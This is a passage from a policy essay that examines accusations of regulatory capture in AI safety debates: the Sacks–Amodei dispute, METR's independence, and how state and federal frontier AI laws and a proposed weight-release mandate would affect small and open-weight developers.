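Sacks answered the first essay within a day. By then he had left his White House post and was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the laboratories they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence if they didn't want it. He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

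Some of Amodei's critics on the left agree about antitrust. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the requested antitrust exemption "a ruse". An agreement on pace could preserve the leading developers' position, whatever its purpose.

Sacks is also right that a company can slow down without permission, as Anthropic did in November. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken, so Amodei wants the others to slow down too. A statute could bind them all without an agreement between competitors, and the second essay's principles take that form. This removes much of the case for an exemption, though it would again involve the government agency that Sacks objected to in August.

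Sacks's point about liability does not match what Amodei now proposes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's statement that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". Amodei also wants any federal law to set mainly minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei and Sacks disagree about whether liability is enough without regulation. The European Union has opted for both regulation, through the AI Act, and strict liability for software, under rules that apply from 9 December 2026.

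Sacks also suggested, on much less evidence, that somebody had "orchestrated" the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned as he quit that AI could kill everyone (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company vested, which makes a financial motive less likely.

Other critics object to the essays for nearly opposite reasons. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar told Amodei's readers that "Laws are better" than blog posts, and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the plan of using "regulatory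 monopolies" to hold China back. Casar plainly doesn't think the proposal is too strict, so a company designing rules mainly to please the public would have had reason to propose stricter ones.

### Whether METR is independent

METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, became the centre of the dispute. Sacks questioned its independence in his September post. The next day Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, published the most detailed version of the charge. Bass (2026) concludes that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He claims that METR depends financially on more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put into a foundation called Good Ventures. He also argues that the same money pays for journalism that spreads fear of AI, so the fear, the evaluator and the company all grow together.

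Parts of this are right. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* didn't verify Bass's claims, but it cites Forbes as reporting that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds all of the couple's Anthropic shares and said they bring "no personal benefit". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation that works with Good Ventures.

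Bass's figures are less certain. Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, so Bass's figure is a maximum. He also says the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's latest tax filing reports assets of $10.1 billion and doesn't name Anthropic. If that sum excludes the shares, even a $7.7 billion stake would be about 43 per cent of the combined total. The shares could be a majority if the filing already included a large part of the stake, but Bass hasn't shown that it did.

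"Payroll" is the wrong word for METR's published funding. METR says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, though the companies give it free use of their models. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. It lists among the funders Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI. METR's rule excludes direct payment from the companies, but not money from foundations that own shares in them. METR could settle the argument by publishing how much of its income comes from such foundations.

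*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of its staff came from Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside from an audit. That is a good standard, but it would be hard to apply today because most people who can evaluate frontier models have worked near a company that builds them.

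Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as his model, work inside banks because the law puts them there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Judging by its published rules, METR meets the first condition, but it depends on Anthropic operationally because it needs the company's permission to enter the building. Anthropic also named Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies have had a commercial partnership since 2025, which is a more direct business tie than any Bass found for METR, although a firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on it.

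The first months of the arrangement gave both sides evidence. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the employees can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model design. METR then reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was under pressure to slow down, although it may have pleased investors.

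Anthropic redacted parts of the report, and the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked why. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, answered on 4 December that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White refused to give it to the committee and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mowshowitz also thinks the laboratories have given evaluators less access than promised because the laboratories have intellectual property to protect. So far, the documented limit on METR is Anthropic's control of information. Different funders wouldn't remove that limit, but a legal guarantee of access, as in Amodei's third principle, might.

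### Bills and money

How each company responded to bills is better evidence than an essay. The table covers three American disputes: SB 1047, the Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024; a proposed ten-year halt to state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025; and SB 53.

| | SB 1047 | Halt to state laws | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought weaker enforcement, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Endorsed it |
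| OpenAI | Opposed it | Had asked for federal policy to override state laws | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied for it | Called it a positive step once it was law |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Supported it | Criticised it |

Apart from Anthropic, these companies mostly resisted the rules or tried to replace them with lighter ones. That fits the view of Carpenter and Moss, who study regulatory capture, that companies unite more easily to weaken rules than to create barriers to entry. Anthropic accepted more regulation than its competitors, but the changes it sought to SB 1047 would have limited the state's power to act before harm occurred. Mowshowitz notes that it also wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, which he takes as a sign that it will have one policy for legal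 compliance and another "for real".

The most damaging evidence against Anthropic is a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and that leaked in the autumn. According to Hot Air, the draft applied to models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws and about a hundredth of what current frontier models use. Amodei says that the rules Anthropic has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". That claim is hard to reconcile with such a low threshold, unless a revenue test or some other exemption excludes smaller developers. Anthropic may have copied the number from the EU, which uses the same one, but a company with its expertise would know that the number was out of date.

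Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised the same draft for overriding important parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous deployments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that he also objected that the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block anything itself. If Calvin is right, the draft protected Anthropic from regulators, while Hot Air complains that it left smaller companies exposed to them. A bill could do both, and that would be the clearest case of capture in this dispute.

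Amodei replied to Calvin publicly and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, among them delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological material aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks circumstances forced some of the decisions. The second essay opposes broad federal override, which is hard to reconcile with the draft as Calvin describes it. Either Anthropic changed its position or its chief executive and its lobbyists wanted different things.

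Opponents of state AI rules started well ahead in spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules in place of state ones, said it raised $125 million in 2025, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and also has other donors. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

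These sums predate the main 2026 campaign, and Meta lobbies on much besides AI. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large industry is paying for safety rules to protect itself. Most of the political money came from people who wanted fewer or weaker rules, and one of the largest donors was the president of a company accused of seeking regulatory capture.

### What the accusers stand to gain

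Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. Nvidia gains from every additional model and would lose sales under the chip export controls that Amodei supports. But it also has a financial interest in Anthropic, in which it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in November 2025. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, and a month later Anthropic and Hugging Face were discussing a role for Hugging Face as an evaluator. By Bass's standard, an evaluator owned by one of Anthropic's investors would be more compromised than METR.

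Meta gains when open models lower the price of a product its competitors sell, and LeCun was a senior Meta employee when he accused those competitors. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups that safety rules might burden, but it also owns shares in OpenAI, so it would not lose everything if rules favoured the largest companies. Ng's fund creates AI start-ups, many of which would rather not pay for a closed model.

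Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest and said that government service had cost him money, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. Sacks advocates light regulation and cheap open models, which would benefit many of those companies. He may well believe what he says, as Amodei may. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit nearly everyone in this dispute.

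### What would show bad faith

A company can profit from a good rule. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on these gases in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The limits were still right, because CFCs damage the ozone layer, as scientists outside DuPont had shown. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check its claims against other evidence and to read its preferred wording closely, but it isn't evidence about whether a model could help to make a weapon.

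Showing bad faith requires evidence that a speaker did not believe their own public argument. For Anthropic, this could be an internal assessment that a danger was small, written while the company was telling Congress it was large, or a message proposing the 10^25 threshold because of which competitors it would cover. For OpenAI, it could be a plan to seek national rules in order to override state laws, and then weaken the national rules. For Meta or Andreessen Horowitz, it could be private testing that found a serious danger in open models while they campaigned against safeguards. For Sacks, it could be advice to the government that he shaped to favour a particular holding.

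None of the accusations made from 2023 to December 2026 came with a document of that kind. The leaked bill comes closest, and its earlier drafts and the emails about them would probably reveal more about Anthropic's motives than either of Amodei's essays.

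## Do AI safety rules shut out small and open-weight developers?

A safety law's text defines whom it covers, so we can find out whom it burdens without knowing a company's motives. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override closely related state laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names these three states' laws as examples.

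### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two categories of developer. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory controlled by a large company isn't exempt from the heavier duties.

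Illinois uses the same two thresholds, as does New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The original version was stricter. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it counted some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make. An open-weight laboratory with rich investors and no sales could have been covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with the revenue test and cut the highest fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment therefore spared laboratories with little revenue, but it also lowered the maximum fines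 for the richest companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the computing threshold but adds a test of spending over three years and a third tier for the largest companies.

| Law or proposal | Status | Computing threshold | Who has heavier duties | What those duties are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million last year | Published safety framework, risk assessments, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
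| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million last year | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million last year | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Bill, in committee when last recorded | Over 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Framework that meets federal minimum standards, registration and fee, yearly outside audit |
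| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Same bill | Over 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed body |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposals | June essay and a leaked draft bill | 10^25 in the leaked draft | Not known | Tests before release, with power to block a model |

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

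Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, also has some light duties. It must publish a short report with each new model and tell the authorities about serious safety incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, Illinois and the federal bill.

### Three invented developers

Suppose there are three companies. The first is a start-up with yearly revenue of $8 million that adapts a published frontier model to read insurance claims, using a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original. The second is an open-weight laboratory that trains its own model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes it. Its revenue was $120 million last year and $200 million over three years, during which it spent $2.5 billion on AI. The third is about the size of OpenAI, with revenue and spending in the tens of billions of dollars.

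| Duty | Start-up | Open-weight laboratory | Company the size of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short report with each new model | Probably none | All four texts | All four texts |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Probably none | All four texts | All four texts |
| Published safety framework | None | Federal bill only | All four texts |
| Registration and fees | None | Federal bill only | New York, Illinois and federal bill |
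| Yearly outside audit | None | Federal bill only | Illinois and federal bill |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed body | None | None | Federal bill only |

The state laws require little of the developer. California's short report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer can put all of this in the model card, the description that usually accompanies a release. California and New York can fine only large frontier developers, although in California an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue a frontier developer of any size.

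The federal bill would put the laboratory in the same tier as companies several times its size. That is defensible for a business that has spent $2.5 billion. It also follows from the bill's spending test, since revenue of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year. But the revenue test leaves a gap that favours open-weight developers. If the laboratory had given its models away and earned less than $50 million, it would have only the light duties, while a closed competitor with an equally capable model and more sales would need a framework and an audit.

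The start-up's position is less certain than the table suggests. All the texts count the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes a frontier model might arguably become a frontier developer itself. California and New York largely prevent this reading by covering only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The FRONTIER Act omits those words. A court would probably not treat a ten-person company as the trainer of another laboratory's model, but if it did, the company could face federal fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which apply to frontier developers of every size. The bill's sponsors claim in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to large investments spares smaller innovators from red tape. Adding California's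 wording to the bill would strengthen that claim.

### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models how long a company would need to comply with the RAISE Act as it then stood. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $220,000 to $560,000, or 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the invented laboratory's revenue last year.

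Language models' cost estimates are weak evidence, and New York doesn't require the outside audit that Illinois and the federal bill do. An auditor with full access to a frontier company's staff and systems might well cost more than all the paperwork. Even if the true cost were ten times the highest estimate, a laboratory that spends more than $800 million a year could pay it. The start-up could not, so the unclear federal wording matters more than what compliance would cost companies that are certainly covered.

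Compliance will also be harder for newcomers than for established companies, in a way that hours of work don't measure. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". The law requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The established companies wrote most of those practices and already employ people who follow them, so a newcomer has more to change. California softens this by letting each developer design its own framework. Under the federal bill, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements within 180 days, and open-weight developers would have reason to follow that process closely.

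### What an open-weight developer cannot do

A law that required developers to recall, monitor or repair downloaded copies of their weights would in effect ban open-weight models above its threshold, because developers cannot do any of these things, however much they spend.

California came close to this in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early draft's definition of a shutdown seemed to include copies held by anyone. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that August that this kill switch would devastate open-source development, because nobody would build on a program that might disappear. Her own start-up, World Labs, had backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which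 campaigned against the bill.

By then the legislature had largely dealt with her objection. The final version applied the shutdown requirement only to models and copies that the developer controlled. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would take over responsibility for the result if it spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power.

The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor adaptations costing less than $10 million would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Anyone can make an open model stop refusing harmful requests for far less than $10 million, so an open-weight developer would have had to answer for what its model could do without those refusals, while a closed developer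 could rely on its filters.

This was a real disadvantage for open models, and Nobel and colleagues are right that a publisher could not carry out some of the duties that critics saw in the bill. But the disadvantage came from a difference in risk. If a model can help someone attack a power grid once its refusals are removed, and its developer cannot prevent this, that is a reason to be careful about publishing it. The rule would have been unfair mainly if courts had expected publishers to guard against harms that their models barely contributed to.

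Governor Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047 was nearly the opposite of the open-source critics' objection. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### What the later laws changed

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a risky model. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. An open-weight developer can comply with all of this, because the framework has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, not published ones.

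The federal bill is also mostly compatible with open weights, but its definition of a critical incident could cause problems. California counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical incident only if someone dies or is hurt. The federal definition drops that condition and includes any unauthorised "modification" of the weights. Apache 2.0 authorises every modification, but under a restrictive licence that forbids removing safeguards, each removal the developer learned of might be an incident it must report within 72 hours. People have made thousands of versions of open models with the safeguards removed. The bill would therefore give developers a reason to choose permissive terms, probably unintentionally.

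The same definition includes "loss of control" of a model, again without requiring an injury. The bill doesn't define the phrase. It presumably refers to a model that escapes human direction, but anyone who publishes a model's weights also gives up control of them in the ordinary sense.

A company the size of Meta would have a larger problem with the bill's top tier. A licensed assessor would have to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. If the assessor found a fault, it would recommend a correction, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. Once a model's weights are published, the developer may have no way to correct the fault. The bill sets no fine for inadequate precautions alone, so an honest answer that nothing can be done would not be a violation.

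The assessor is in a more awkward position because it would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Released weights can't be repaired later as a closed model can, so an assessor that approves their release has to be right about everything that strangers may do to them. It could reasonably decide that approval isn't worth the risk. This partly supports the charge that the rules favour closed laboratories, although it concerns only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Regulators could reduce the bias by judging an assessor on what it could have known at the time.

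### Who would do the audits

Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026), while Virginia has ordered a study of whether a system of verification organisations would work. In Illinois, the auditor must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

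Few organisations are likely to meet all these conditions. For example, METR, Accenture and Hugging Face all have actual or possible financial links to Anthropic. A regulator would exclude some of the most experienced candidates if it read "financial interest" strictly, but would invite the same accusation METR has already faced if it read the term loosely.

The FRONTIER Act goes further for its licensed assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations. They would have to disclose their funding sources, show that they are independent of the AI industry, and certify in every report that they have no conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on how many such organisations existed, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and what threatened their independence. The bill would also protect assessors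 from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by their wilful misconduct. This should attract more assessors, but it also gives them one less reason to be thorough.

The very largest companies would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the government licenses the first organisation with capacity to take a client, which protects them if assessors are scarce. The ordinary yearly audit has no such delay. Every large developer would need an auditor within a year of the bill's passage, or within 90 days of qualifying if that came later, even if hardly any were available. The hypothetical laboratory would then compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the same few auditors, and could face daily fines if it failed to hire one. Adding a sentence to the bill that postpones the audit until enough auditors exist would solve this, and would help well-funded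 open-weight developers more than any other change.

Under both Illinois law and the federal bill, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Companies similarly choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again. A regulator could instead assign auditors or limit how long an auditor may keep a client.

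In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by the industry. The existing model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which is funded largely by fees from the firms it supervises. Industry money would let such a body pay enough to hire engineers away from AI laboratories. But most of its budget would then come from the companies with the most to lose from a strict standard.

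How much this matters depends on who sets the fees and appoints the board. A company cannot withdraw a fee fixed by law after an unwelcome finding, but a voluntary sponsor can withdraw its funding. If board seats were allocated by contribution, a few closed laboratories could write the tests that open-weight developers had to pass. Reserving most seats for people with no stake in any developer would help, though the same shortage of qualified people would make those seats hard to fill.

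### Federal restrictions and open weights

In June 2026, the federal government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which critics accuse of wanting regulation for their own benefit. The Commerce Department's order could cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic controlled the only copies. A similar order to Moonshot after it published Kimi K3 would have left every downloaded copy working. A closed developer is therefore easier to regulate in this respect than an open one, and it faces burdens that its open competitors can escape.

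President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models a few days before lawmakers released an earlier draft of the federal bill, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported. The reviews are voluntary, so developers can decline them without being excluded. Government testers can also examine an open-weight model without its maker's cooperation, as the British and American institutes have done with Chinese models. These tests let governments warn people about a model, but not stop a release or recall one.

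The federal bill would explicitly cover open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy, and it lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial change that can require a new risk assessment. A company that had sold a model as a service for six months might therefore have to assess it again before publishing it. A second assessment is sensible because publication removes the safeguards that the first one took into account.

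The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Wilful violations could bring ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them.

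An order from the Secretary against the hypothetical laboratory would force it to take down its download page. The order's description would cover the start-up's version, but the start-up might not have to comply, since it may never have dealt with the laboratory. A cloud company that hosts the model under a contract, as Kimi K3's licence requires of larger hosts, looks more like a participant than someone who got the files from a stranger. Emergency orders would therefore stop a closed model almost completely, but an open one mainly where businesses offered it publicly.

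Developers would gain some protection in return. Federal officials, including the president, could use only these orders to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. The Commerce Department might still send letters like the one Anthropic received if it relied on other grounds.

The bill's override of state law could also affect release mandates, because it would stop states from imposing new requirements that developers provide access to weights or source code for an outside assessment of catastrophic risk. This clause would probably block a state law that compelled publication so that outsiders could inspect models for such risks, but it might not block one meant to increase competition. The earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, whereas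 the override in H.R. 9925 covers a narrower set of subjects but has no end date.

### When open models reach the threshold

A threshold that exempts most open-weight developers today may not do so for long. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will probably be well behind the frontier by then, and some will come from developers with far less money than OpenAI. On paper, the state laws also apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. But California could fine a laboratory in San Francisco much more easily than one in Beijing, so American open-weight developers might have to follow rules that their Chinese competitors ignore.

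In the three states, however, a company that exceeds only the computing threshold must publish the short report and report serious incidents. In California and Illinois, it must also follow whistleblower rules. The expensive duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The objection is therefore much stronger against laws without a revenue or spending test. Anthropic's leaked draft, with its threshold of 10^25, would be such a law unless it exempted smaller developers in some other way. The tests before release that Amodei asked for in June would also burden a small open-weight laboratory more than any duty now in force, because the laboratory might have nothing else to sell while it waited.

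From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year after consulting groups that include the open-source community, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them by regulation.

That restriction protects small developers from an agency that wants to extend its reach. It would also prevent the department from responding if a cheap model became dangerous, a possibility that worried Newsom in 2024. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. If the federal bill passed in its present form, Congress would have to write that legislation, because the override would largely prevent states from adopting their own reporting or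 audit rules.

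## Would a release mandate itself escape capture?

Gold expects the leading laboratories to shape any rule about thresholds or evaluators, "because nobody else understands the technical details well enough to write it". He thinks his own rule avoids this because it leaves companies nothing to game. It has a real advantage in that anyone can check on launch day whether a company has posted its weights, whereas most safety rules need an inspector. But a statute would have to define several of the terms Gold uses, and the people who best understand what a complete set of weights contains work for the companies that would have to publish them.

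### Complying in form only

| Term to define | How a company could comply in form only | A tighter rule and its drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Build the service from several models and publish only the one that writes the final answer | Cover every model that contributes to an answer, which would also catch parts bought from small suppliers |
| Offered to the public | Sell only through private contracts, or sell finished code and reports instead of access | Cover every sale to an outsider, which would also catch a model made for one hospital |
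| Complete weights | Publish a compressed copy that performs worse than the paid service | Require equal test results, for which somebody has to choose the tests |
| Permitted licence | End the licence after any breach, however small, so that no business dares to rely on it | Prescribe one permissive licence, which costs developers the most income |
| Delay, if the law allows one | Sell a "preview" for a year and start the clock at the official launch | Start the clock at the first sale, which discourages small trials |
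| Exemptions | Call the product research and let anyone join the study for a monthly fee | Exempt only models that no outsider uses, so that inviting outside safety testers would trigger release |

Developers also keep changing their models after launch. If an update doesn't count as a new model, a company could launch a mediocre model, publish its weights as the law requires, and upgrade the paid service the next day. If every update counts, the company would have to publish a new set of files, perhaps more than a terabyte in size, each time it corrected a small fault. Congress would have to say how large a change makes a new model, and any threshold would give companies a reason to keep their updates just below it.

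Outsiders could catch most weakened copies by running the same questions through the published weights and the paid service and comparing the results. But the company could reply, perhaps correctly, that its service does better because of the search tools, instructions and software around the model, which someone who downloaded the weights would not get.

Google gained users from this kind of partial openness without creating new competitors. Nobel and colleagues describe how it published the Android operating system, which attracted app makers and customers but didn't make it easier for others to innovate on the operating system itself. An AI company could likewise publish its weights and keep the parts that make the product convenient. But requiring it to publish those parts too would let attackers study the filters and learn how to get past the ones on the paid service.

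Gold predicts that safety regulation will grow more complex "because every incident adds a rule and no rule ever gets removed". The claim that no rule is ever removed is too strong, since New York softened the RAISE Act before it took effect. But incidents would probably add rules to Gold's own law too. After the first upgrade, for example, Congress would want a definition of an update, and the laboratories would offer to help write it.

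### Who writes the licence

Once a legislature has chosen a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, few decisions remain, because a student and a cloud company get the same rights. A restrictive licence requires someone to sort people into groups. Anthropic and Cursor both offer coding tools, so Anthropic could call Cursor a competitor, while Cursor could describe itself as a customer of the AI laboratories. A professor who owns a start-up might be both a researcher and a competitor.

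The thresholds in a licence matter just as much. Meta's user limit for Llama affects only a handful of very large companies, while Moonshot's revenue limit for Kimi K3 affects almost every cloud platform that sells access to models. A statute would also need a threshold, and companies near it would lobby to change it.

If developers wrote their own licences, they would presumably give away as little as the law allowed. Congress could write the terms instead, but it would be slow to correct a mistake. An agency could correct mistakes faster, but if it decided who may host frontier models, it would control entry to the market, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines. The agency would also depend on developers to report breaches, and a developer could report a new competitor but overlook the same breach by a partner.

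A lot of money would depend on these details. In the earlier hypothetical example, the choice between a non-commercial and a permissive licence was worth $4.32 billion on one model. A company in that position could spend a hundred times what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025 to get the narrower licence, and still gain far more than it spent.

A legislature that mainly feared capture should therefore choose a permissive licence, because it leaves the fewest decisions to lobby over. But developers would fight that version of the bill hardest, because it costs them the most and gives them the least legal control over misuse.

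### Who would gain

Nvidia would probably sell more chips, and cloud companies would have new models to rent out. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can already host open models. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so as shareholders both would lose some of what they gained as hosts. Specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks probably have less to lose.

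Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, could also benefit from a mandate. Nobel and colleagues call its release of Llama "a calculated play", partly meant to put rivals that charge for access at a disadvantage. A mandate would impose that disadvantage on them directly.

A mandate that covered only weights would move profit from companies that train models to companies that own the computing hardware. Nobel and colleagues think suppliers of computing power have an economic interest in keeping it scarce. They might therefore lobby for free model weights and against any measure to share data centres.

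Developers of open models have mixed interests. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that the French company Mistral raised 3 billion euros at a valuation of 21 billion by selling sovereign AI with open weights. If European governments could download Fable and run it themselves, Mistral would have a much stronger free competitor.

None of these companies has asked for a mandate. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft "shepherded" the July letter on open weights and reads the letter as an attempt to head off a ban. The signatories may dislike the precedent a mandate would set, since many of them sell closed software, but this is a guess. They might change their minds if a bill looked likely to pass and they could shape its terms.

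A law that took several billion dollars from one group of large companies and gave much of it to another would attract lobbyists from both.

### Laws that already reward openness

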